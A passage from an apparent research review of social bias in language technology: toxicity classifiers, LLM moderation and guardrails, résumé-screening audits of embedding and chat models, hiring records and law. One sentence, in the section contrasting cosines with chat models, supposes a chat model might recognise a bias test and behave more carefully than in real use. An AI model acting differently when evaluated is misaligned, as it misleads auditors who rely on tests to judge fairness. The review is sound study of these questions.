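Vectors from news articles were no better than vectors from the web. Numberbatch, Speer's own project, includes a debiasing step that extends Bolukbasi and colleagues' method to several kinds of prejudice. Using Numberbatch instead of GloVe reduced F by 71 per cent and made the scorer more accurate. Speer concluded that a scorer can be made fairer without becoming less accurate. But Numberbatch also draws on a database of general knowledge, which may explain the gain in accuracy and some of the fall in F. As with the WEAT, rarity may explain part of the original gap, since several of the Black names, such as "Percell" and "Lashandra", are uncommon.

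A follow-up, ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*, describes a similar pattern in Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The Perspective team replied that names such as "DeShawn" scored as more toxic only because the classifier's vocabulary lacked them but included typical white names. That would be a different cause, but comments containing the name "DeShawn" would still score as more toxic.

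### Two hundred sentiment systems

In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) looked for the same fault in other people's software. Fifty teams had entered 219 submissions in a competition to score tweets from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or overall positivity. They also had to score 8,640 extra sentences, and learned only afterwards that these tested for bias. Many of the sentences differed only in the person mentioned, as in "The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "Amanda". The table shows how many submissions consistently scored sentences with one set of names higher.

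| Score | Higher with African American names | Higher with European American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Positivity | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Between 75 and 86 per cent of submissions, depending on the emotion, also gave consistently higher scores to one sex. Most of these scored women higher for anger and joy, and men higher for fear. The differences were small, at most 0.03 on average, although one pair of sentences differed by 0.34.

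Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not have enough information about the submissions to identify the cause, but their baseline system provides some evidence. It learned only from the words in the labelled tweets, without vectors or any other outside resource. Its scores hardly changed with race, with differences spanning less than 0.002, and for anger, fear and sadness they tended to be higher with European American names, the opposite of most submissions. The labelled tweets are therefore an unlikely source of the racial pattern, and the vectors and other resources that the teams added are a more likely one. For gender, the baseline's differences spanned up to 0.2, so the labelled tweets probably contributed.

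### Comments that contain "gay"

Early versions of a toxicity classifier at Jigsaw gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced this to the make-up of the classifier's training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. People had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to make someone want to leave the discussion.

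The first two columns of figures below come from their counts. The last follows from Bayes' rule, using the 9.6 per cent of comments in their test set that were toxic:

P(toxic | word) = P(word | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(word)

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Estimated share of comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
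| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A program that flagged every comment containing "gay" would be right more often than wrong on this data. A program trained on the data could wrongly flag harmless comments with the word, even if every label were correct and the word vectors were neutral, because the data has too few harmless uses of it.

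Dixon and colleagues expanded the training data with 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. For each word, they added enough passages to lower the toxic share of the texts containing it to the average. They did this separately for short and long comments because toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they trained another version of the classifier with 4,620 random passages added instead. They tested all versions on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting different group names into templates such as "I hate all …" and "I am a … person, ask me anything".

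They then added up how far each word's error rate was from the overall rate. For harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly flagged, the total fell by 29 per cent with the chosen passages and rose by 5 per cent with the random ones. For toxic sentences that it missed, the total fell by 16 per cent. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The balance of examples was therefore a cause of the problem, but more than two-thirds of the unevenness in wrongful flags remained.

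### Mentions of disability

*Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) reports that Perspective API gave "I am a person" a toxicity score of 0.08 and "I am a tall person" 0.03. It gave "I am a blind person" 0.39, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62.

Such bare sentences overstate the effect in ordinary text. Hutchinson and colleagues also took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with phrases for people with disabilities. Phrases that published guidelines recommend, such as "a person with depression", raised the toxicity score by an average of 0.007, compared with 0.057 for phrases that the guidelines advise against, such as "an insane person". Some categories of disability had a larger effect even with recommended wording.

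Hutchinson and colleagues looked for a source of bias in a public collection of online comments. People had labelled 21 per cent of the 4,889 comments about mental illness as toxic, compared with 8 per cent of all comments. The researchers then balanced the numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments and searched for words that were unusually common beside mentions of mental illness. These included "homeless", "guns" and "drugs", and such words as a group were more strongly associated with mental illness than words about treatment were. Word vectors learned from this text would place mental illness near violence and poverty even if the writers were sympathetic. The other types of disability each had fewer than 100 comments, which were too few for the same analysis and would give a classifier little to learn from.

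### African American English and the raters

A toxicity classifier can also penalise people for how they write, even when they mention no group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied African American English (AAE), a dialect that many, but not all, Black Americans use. Perspective API rated "I saw him yesterday" 6 per cent toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 per cent, although AAE speakers consider the second sentence inoffensive.

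Sap and colleagues took two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. Tweets that were more likely to be in African American English (AAE) were more often labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35). They then trained a classifier on each collection, starting from GloVe vectors, and compared its predictions with the workers' labels. The label "none" means that a tweet fits none of the unwanted categories, which in the second collection included spam.

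| Error | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection, wrongly "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First collection, wrongly "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Second collection, wrongly "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection, wrongly "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers wrongly flagged far more tweets in AAE than in white-aligned English, where they missed more unwanted tweets. These figures are accurate only if the workers labelled the tweets correctly. If the workers also mistook harmless AAE for abuse, the true rate of wrongful flags would be even higher.

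To test the labels, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets under three sets of instructions. The table gives the percentage of ratings in which workers called an AAE tweet offensive.

| What the workers saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and a prompt to consider the author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

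Both kinds of instruction significantly reduced the average rating for offence to anyone, but only the prompt about race significantly reduced the rating for offence to the workers themselves. Some of the racial gap therefore comes from the labels, and neither neutral vectors nor a better balance of examples would remove that part. The experiment doesn't establish which ratings are right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new ratings to see how much fairer it would be.

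The problem extends beyond their two collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets. Replacing human raters with language models does not remove the bias. *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection* used models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 to label seven datasets, and classifiers trained on those labels still wrongly flagged AAE more often than standard English.

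### Missed abuse and suppressed speech

A classifier that relies on particular words is prone to missing abuse and flagging harmless text. Missed abuse leaves its targets with less protection, and false flags can silence people who describe themselves, answer an insult or use their own dialect.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. Perspective API missed 75 per cent of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly indirect hate speech, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones. One ToxiGen sentence contains no slur and names no race, but claims that people's worth depends on the melanin in their skin. In HateXplain, which contains short posts with explicit language, Perspective API missed 21 per cent of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged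 42 per cent of the harmless ones.

Other services made different mistakes. Google's general text service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people as toxic, although only 200 were, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues also changed only the group words in sentences, replacing words for majority groups with words for minorities. "Gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while words for Latino people usually lowered it slightly.

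The services disclose little about their training data, but public collections of hate speech suggest a cause. In HateXplain, 85 per cent of the sentences containing the neutral minority terms from this test were labelled "hate speech". A service trained on such a collection would be exposed to the same imbalance that Dixon and colleagues found in Wikipedia comments.

The harm also depends on what a website does with the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that deleting high-scoring comments would make it harder to discuss gay people's lives on the site. If moderators instead reviewed every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same bias would get comments containing "gay" published sooner.

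### Moderation by language models

Jigsaw has deprecated Perspective API, and platforms are turning to language models that apply a written policy. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that these models still suppress harmless speech about minorities and miss some kinds of prejudice. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) tested one traditional service and four aimed at generative AI, and found that they wrongly flagged identity-related text more often than other text. The stated reasons followed stereotypes. Text about disability was more often flagged for self-harm or health, and text about non-Christian religions was more often flagged for violence or hate.

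*Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that guardrail models, which screen the input and output of chatbots, detect openly hateful text well but often miss stereotypes. Such a filter could block an insult but let through a polite claim that women are bad at mathematics. The F1 score of one model, Llama Guard 3, ranged from 0 to 90 per cent depending on the dataset.

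Reclaimed slurs are a harder test, because the same word can be an insult from an outsider and a friendly greeting within the group. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women, and had members of each group judge them. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) then compared those judgements with the output of four moderation models and four general language models.

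The models' agreement with the majority judgement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest for the slur against Black people, where the best model reached 0.04. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. Its makers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts, so it may do better on those requests.

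The low agreement is partly due to people disagreeing with each other. Chance and colleagues found that agreement among members of the same group was just 0.06 on the slur against Black people and 0.21 on the one against women. No model could closely match judgements that vary this much, but that does not justify flagging every reclaimed use.

Giving the models definitions of reclaimed and insulting use helped some and made others worse. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, that reclaimed language did not violate the policy, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for real insults, so the model would miss more abuse. The general models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, all from 2024, so these results do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 handle reclaimed slurs.

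### Filters on training text

Developers of language models also use toxicity classifiers and lists of banned words to filter the text used to train the models. The errors described above would then affect what the models learn about a group and whose writing they learn it from. For example, a list that includes a reclaimed slur removes friendly uses along with insults.

The results on dialect give a rough idea of how filtering could change a corpus. On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, one of Sap and colleagues' classifiers gave tweets in African American English (AAE) an average probability of 38.7 per cent of being "offensive", compared with 18.5 per cent for tweets in white-aligned English. If a corpus were one-tenth AAE and nine-tenths white-aligned English, and a filter deleted those percentages of each, about 6.1 tweets in AAE and 73.4 in white-aligned English would remain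 from every 100. The share of AAE would fall from 10 to 7.7 per cent.

Filtering can still weaken a hostile association. Suppose that 58 of 100 comments containing "gay" are toxic and 42 are harmless, the proportions estimated for the Wikipedia data. A filter that deleted 90 per cent of the toxic comments and half of the harmless ones would leave about 6 toxic and 21 harmless. The toxic share would fall from 58 to 22 per cent, which should move the word's vector away from hostile words. But the filter would also remove half of the harmless text about gay people, a loss that some researchers call erasure.

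The filter would also increase the share of remaining hostile text that consists of polite claims that a group is inferior, because classifiers often miss indirect hate speech. Deleting harmless mentions would affect rare group names most, because they have few to begin with, and some could become too rare to get a vector.

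## Résumé screening in simulated audits and real hiring records

Hiring is the usual example of how stereotypes in word vectors might lead to discrimination. The biographies study tested programs that guess a person's occupation, but recruitment software ranks applicants for a particular job, and recruiters may never see the ones ranked near the bottom. Most of the evidence comes from simulated audits, where researchers change a name or pronoun on a CV and check whether the software treats the CV differently. One study used a vendor's records of real applications instead.

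### Ranking CVs against a job description

An embedding model computes one vector for the job description and one for each CV. The software ranks the CVs by their cosine similarity to the job description and passes the highest-ranked ones to a recruiter. This method doesn't require examples of past hiring decisions, so it avoids copying past recruiters' prejudices, but anything the vectors encode about a name can affect the ranking. Even a tiny effect matters near the cut-off. If two CVs differ only in the name and have cosines of 0.812 and 0.811, and the cut-off falls between them, only one reaches the recruiter.

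Working systems often add other steps. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) describes a system in which a language model first extracts information from the CVs and job descriptions. A search then combines vectors with keyword matching, and database rules filter the results. If the first step leaves out the applicant's name, the vectors cannot reflect it. Audits that embed the whole CV therefore test the embedding model rather than every product that uses it.

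### Swapping names on 554 résumés

In the best-known audit, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models built on the language model Mistral-7B: E5-mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. They took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from public collections, in nine occupations including engineers, accountants and secondary school teachers. As a check, they confirmed that résumés' cosine similarity was on average 0.044 higher with job descriptions from their own occupation than with others.

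They then made 80 copies of each résumé, each with a different first name. Twenty names were typical of each of four groups: Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The surname was always Williams, whose bearers are about equally likely to be Black or White. For each job description, they took the résumés from the same occupation and selected the 10 per cent with the highest cosines. Since every group had the same qualifications, an unbiased model would select each group equally often. Each comparison had 27 significance tests, one for each of three models in each of nine occupations. The table shows the percentage of tests that favoured each group.

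| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9 | 11.1 | 37.0 |
| White men and White women | 18.5 | 25.9 | 55.6 |
| White women and Black women | 48.1 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7 | 14.8 | 18.5 |
| White men and Black men | 100 | 0 | 0 |

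The 85.1 per cent is a share of tests, so it doesn't mean that a White applicant beats an equally qualified Black one 85 per cent of the time. The tests covered so many résumés that even a small difference could be statistically significant. For accountants, 133 résumés with 80 names each make 10,640 documents. Selecting a tenth of them for each of 99 job descriptions gives about 105,000 selections. If the test pools them all, a split of 50.5 to 49.5 per cent would be significant. The published figures also average over job descriptions, as *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) notes, so they don't show how much an applicant's chances vary between vacancies.

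Résumés with Black men's names did worst, and every test favoured White men's names over them. The overall lead of men's names is harder to interpret, because more tests favoured women than men both within White names and within Black names. The cut-off may explain this, since the top tenth of a pool with all four groups differs from the top tenth of a pool with two.

The preferences also didn't follow occupational stereotypes. The only tests that favoured women's names overall came from GritLM, and one of them was for engineers, although only 15 per cent of engineers in the United States are women. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat White and male as the default in every occupation.

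### Rare names and the result for race

Wilson and Caliskan chose their main set of names to resemble a real pool of American applicants. White Americans outnumber Black Americans by about 5.5 to one, so the researchers picked White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black names. When they used White names as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, and Black names did better in 51.9 per cent of the tests and White names in 22.2 per cent.

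Van Loon and colleagues had found a similar problem with the WEAT on tweets, where the rarity of Black names accounted for much of the apparent bias. If Black applicants' names are rarer on average, software that penalizes rare names still disadvantages them as a group. But the reversal is strong evidence that stereotypes alone do not explain the main result. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) likewise concludes that the audit shows that names affect the ranking but does not determine whether learned associations, name frequency or something else is responsible.

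Better controls can help separate these causes. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) matches names by frequency and swaps names within a group, such as one White woman's name for another's. It also makes changes unrelated to identity, such as swapping random characters or replacing line breaks with spaces. If a swap within a group moves a CV as far in the ranking as a swap between groups, the ranking is unstable, but the movement is not evidence of racial bias.

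### Masculine and feminine CVs in five languages

Job titles and adjectives in a French, Spanish or German CV can reveal the applicant's gender even without a name. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), who work for the freelance platform Malt, tested how this affects ranking in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*. A language model wrote 4,019 freelancer profiles, then rewrote 669 of them with the other gender's pronouns, agreements and job titles. The researchers used 11 embedding models to rank both versions of these 669 profiles against 200 project descriptions, keeping the competing profiles unchanged.

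The table shows four of the models. Ranking quality is a standard score with a maximum of 1. The third column gives the percentage of cases in which both versions of a profile reached the top ten, counting only cases in which at least one did. Direction runs from −1, when every change of rank favours the masculine version, to 1, when every change favours the feminine one.

| Model | Ranking quality | Both versions in top ten, French | Direction, French | Average change in rank, French | Average change in rank, English |
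|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | 0.47 | 20% | −0.99 | 525 | 0.41 |
| Nomic Embed (v2) | 0.60 | 42% | −0.82 | 198 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.65 | 83% | −0.22 | 106 | 0.46 |
| Arctic Embed (v2, large) | 0.72 | 74% | −0.04 | 114 | 0.04 |

With E5, four out of five French profiles that reached the top ten in one version missed it in the other, and the masculine version almost always ranked higher. Most of the large changes in rank happened far below the positions a recruiter would look at. Arctic Embed ranked profiles best and barely favoured either gender in French, so good rankings don't require a masculine bias. But in about a quarter of the French cases, the wording still determined whether a profile reached Arctic Embed's top ten.

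English rankings hardly moved, because only a few pronouns differed between the two versions. An embedding model that passes an English test of gendered wording may therefore fail the same test in French. Jouanneau and colleagues did not test names, so their result doesn't contradict Wilson and Caliskan.

### Age, disability and other signals

Most audits cover only race and gender. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of them at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, also tested signals of age, disability, language and place of residence. They ranked 100 synthetic candidates for each of five jobs, then added one of nine signals to the CVs and ranked them again. The average cosine similarity changed by less than 0.01 in every case, and at most 3.2 per cent of candidates moved into or out of the top ten.

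That 3.2 per cent looks small because 90 of the 100 candidates started outside the top ten. In the most affected cases, 16 per cent of the shortlisted candidates lost their places. The same number of candidates entered the shortlist as left it, which suggests that all 100 received the same signal. If so, the test shows how much the signal disturbs the ranking, but not whether a disabled applicant would lose a place to someone without a disability. Yashwant and colleagues present the figures as an illustration of their method, not as a finding about a real product.

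### Gender after the obvious clues are gone

Employers can delete names, pronouns and titles before software reads a CV. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested this on 24,000 synthetic profiles, each with a short biography and structured data on education, experience and languages. A classifier identified the person's gender from the original biographies with 96.9 to 99.5 per cent accuracy, depending on which of nine embedding models supplied the vectors. After deletion, accuracy still ranged from 74.5 per cent with fastText to 80.2 per cent with OpenAI's larger model, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The classifier also used the structured data, so some of this accuracy may not come from the vectors.

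A program that can detect gender does not necessarily use it. In this study, the researchers trained the program on suitability scores that deliberately included a gender bias, to imitate real hiring records. The information about gender in the vectors therefore helped the program predict the scores.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known real example of software learning from a biased record. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) reports that the tool was trained on ten years of the company's own résumé data. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. The case is good evidence that a program can turn indirect signs of gender into lower scores, and that leaving out an explicit gender field is not enough to prevent this. Because the tool could have learned the same preference from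 the company's own data, the case doesn't show that pre-trained vectors cause discrimination by themselves.

### Adversarial training

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also tried to make their program ignore gender through adversarial training. The first layers of the network turn the biography's vector and the structured data into a shared internal vector. One branch of the network predicts the suitability score from this vector, and another predicts gender. The total error is

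L = L(score) + λ L(gender)

where λ is a setting that controls the weight of the gender error. The gender branch learns in the usual way and becomes better at its task. But when the adjustments for gender pass back to the shared layers, the program reverses their sign, so those layers change in the direction that makes gender harder to predict.

Suppose raising one number in the shared layers would reduce the score error by 3 units and the gender error by 5. With λ set to 1, ordinary training on both tasks would raise the number, since the total error would fall by 8. With the sign reversed, the gender term counts as an increase of 5, so the total would rise by 2. The program therefore lowers the number, giving up some accuracy on the scores to hide gender. Unlike some projection methods, this method has no mathematical guarantee, and another program might still find gender in the result.

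The dataset also has unbiased scores, which the program never saw in training. The researchers used these to identify the 100 best candidates in the test data, about half of them women, and counted how many appeared in the program's top 100. The table shows their results averaged over the nine embedding models.

| Biographies | Training | Best men found | Best women found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 93% | 40% |
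| Original | Adversarial | 91% | 61% |
| Gender clues deleted | Ordinary | 82% | 66% |
| Gender clues deleted | Adversarial | 88% | 69% |

With the original biographies, adversarial training reduced the gap between men and women for every embedding model. Deleting the gender clues instead reduced it more. Adding adversarial training after deletion narrowed the gap for five models and widened it for four. Deletion may work less well on real CVs because their clues, such as membership of a women's chess club, are more varied than those in these synthetic biographies.

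### Chat models as recruiters

Recruiters can also ask a chat model to judge a CV. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 such models whether to invite fictitious candidates to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically White. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, invited candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. That is slightly more than the 1.6-point gap an earlier experiment found among large American employers.

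Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference between Black and White names. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or gender.

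Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to prevent discrimination first overcorrected the bias and later came closer to neutrality. They did not test this explanation, and only one of the models they studied dates from before 2024. The job postings included the employer, title, place and date but no list of requirements, so the models had little to compare the candidates against.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether bias in hiring, lending and medical triage depends on how the question is put. They used five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking several together. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal, and none of their 36 comparisons between groups was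 significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Ratings of Black applicants were 0.047 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. This difference was in the same direction as most of Gao and colleagues' results but did not reach the corrected threshold.

Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any effect of race. The models always ranked four applications equal when they differed only in name, but also when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so these ties are not evidence of a suppressed racial preference. The useful evidence comes from lists in which the applications also varied in quality. The models never ranked all the applications in these lists equal, although the instructions allowed ties.

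Details other than names can also suggest a person's background. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 CVs for professional jobs in Sydney and made 620 versions by varying a passage on community activities and interests to hint at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 76 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was 100 per cent with the plainest hints and ranged from 9 to 69 per cent with the faintest. Yet the suitability scores of minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

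Chen and Xiao also show how an audit can create the appearance of discrimination. When they made the models choose between two CVs and forbade ties, one group was selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates in one comparison. But the models mostly picked whichever CV came first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models rated at least 94 per cent of the pairs equal.

A small gap between groups is reassuring only if the model can tell suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. Webster audited eight AI platforms and found that several of the less biased ones could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Most of Chen and Xiao's models shortlisted every candidate, so those models' shortlisting rates could not differ between groups. This objection applies less to Vohra and Ravikiran, whose models shortlisted 56 per cent of candidates.

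Results from one country may not apply to another. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes mixed evidence from India. One study found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, while another found that changing names in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

### Why cosines and chat models may disagree

The audits of embedding models found effects more often than most recent audits of chat models, partly because the two methods produce different kinds of output. A cosine can take almost any value, so two copies of a CV with different names will rarely have exactly the same score. A strict cut-off can then select one copy and reject the other because of a meaningless difference. A chat model that answers yes or no, or gives a rating from 1 to 5, can give both copies the same result.

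Embedding models and chat models are also trained differently. Embedding models learn to place related texts close together, a task that doesn't train them to ignore names. Developers also train chat models to follow instructions, often including instructions to avoid discrimination. A chat model may recognise an obvious test of bias and respond more carefully than it would in real use. Vohra and Ravikiran found that their models nearly always recognised the obvious versions of their test.

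A text embedding represents the whole résumé as a single vector, and the name has more influence on that vector when there is little other text. When Wilson and Caliskan reduced each résumé to a name and an occupation, the share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63 to 85 per cent. A chat model can give the name no weight, although its answer may depend on the order of the candidates.

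These explanations are plausible but largely untested, because the audits used different CVs, names and measures. A fair comparison would give the same applicants to both kinds of model. The difference between the models matters in systems that use vectors to choose a shortlist and a chat model to assess it, because even a perfectly fair chat model cannot help applicants who were left off the shortlist.

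### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a hiring software vendor, to study what happens to real applicants, which simulated audits can't show. From December 2018 to December 2022, about 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications through the software for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each application, the software either recommended the applicant or did not, and employers typically rejected those it did not recommend.

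The researchers applied the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to test for adverse impact. They divided each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, for Black applicants, was 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes the test.

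Totals like these can hide large differences between positions. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs, with the results below.

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 | 50 | 0.71 |
| Finance job | 50 | 70 | 0.71 |
| Both together | 120 | 120 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, one disadvantaging White applicants and the other Black applicants, but the combined results look perfectly equal. Bommasani and colleagues therefore examined each position separately, including only positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race.

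| Group | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to them | Number of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 10.6% | 25.9% | 39,986 |
| Asian applicants | 5.3% | 14.7% | 115,317 |

If these positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. Black applicants sent 26 per cent of their applications to such positions, and 30.7 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one. Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the 26 per cent figure as the share of applicants. About 60 per cent of all applicants did not state their race, so the number of people affected is probably larger.

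However, the study does not test word embeddings. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and processing speed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes one that measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons. For each job, the software compared an applicant's play with that of at least 50 current employees. It did not score names, CV text or any other language, so stereotypes in word vectors cannot explain the adverse impact. pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model it built.

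Averaging over many occupations hid unfair rankings for individual jobs in these records, and it could do the same in an audit of embeddings. The study also found that the same people tended to be rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent received no recommendation, more than if the decisions had been independent. In a large experiment that sent fictitious CVs to different employers, the number of applicants rejected by every employer was close to what chance would predict. If many employers used the same text-embedding model, the same people might also be rejected repeatedly, but testing this would require records from CV screening.

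### Treatment under US and EU law

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* explains that the law covers both intentional discrimination (disparate treatment) and unintended effects that are unjustified or avoidable (disparate impact). If an employer unknowingly used a biased ranking, disparate impact would be the more natural claim.

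The four-fifths rule can apply to a shortlist made with vectors. If the software selects 11 per cent of White applicants and 9 per cent of equally numerous Black applicants, the ratio is 0.82, which passes because it is above 0.8, although White applicants fill 55 per cent of the places. With 12 and 8 per cent, the ratio is 0.67 and could prompt an investigation. The percentages of significant tests that Wilson and Caliskan report do not show which of these cases their models resemble. Failing the rule does not prove that an employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues note that a court may also consider whether a less discriminatory procedure would have met the same business need.

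A 2025 executive order from President Trump put disparate-impact liability under scrutiny, so the future of these claims is uncertain. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance appears to let auditors combine data from several employers, which could hide the kind of adverse impact they found.

The main court case concerns Workday, a company that sells recruitment software to many large employers. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, according to a Reuters report that Gao and colleagues cite. The ruling does not decide whether the software discriminates.

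The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, which would normally include tools that rank CVs using embeddings. Such systems must meet requirements on bias, transparency and human oversight, but the Act sets no numerical limit like the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that these duties apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so the actual start date depends on the final form of that amendment.

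## Experiments on people who see stereotyped output

Researchers test whether stereotyped output changes what people believe or do by randomly assigning participants to see more or less of it, then comparing their answers. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and earlier beliefs, which rules these out as the main explanation for a clear difference afterwards. Audits, by contrast, measure what hiring software recommends, and studies of historical text can only correlate writing with society. Some experiments compare separate groups, while others show each person both kinds of material, which requires fewer participants but makes it easier for them to guess the purpose.

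### Image results for unfamiliar jobs

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for the local word for "person" in 52 countries. The share of men in the first 100 results was higher in countries with greater gender inequality (a correlation of 0.50). Men made up about 90 per cent of these results in Hungary and Turkey and about 50 per cent in Iceland and Finland.

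They then used these two proportions in an experiment with 130 people in the United States. Each participant judged four jobs that few Americans know: chandler, draper, peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). For each job, the participant saw a randomly chosen page of image results with either 90 or 50 per cent men. The table shows how often participants picked the woman. Most of the percentages are calculated from the published test statistics.

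| Question | 90% men in images | 50% men in images |
|---|---|---|
| Who is more likely to do this job? (before the images) | 36% | 39% |
| Who is more likely to do this job? (after) | 31% | 58% |
| Who is more likely to be hired? | 27% | 56% |
| Which of these two applicants would you choose? | 39% | 64% |

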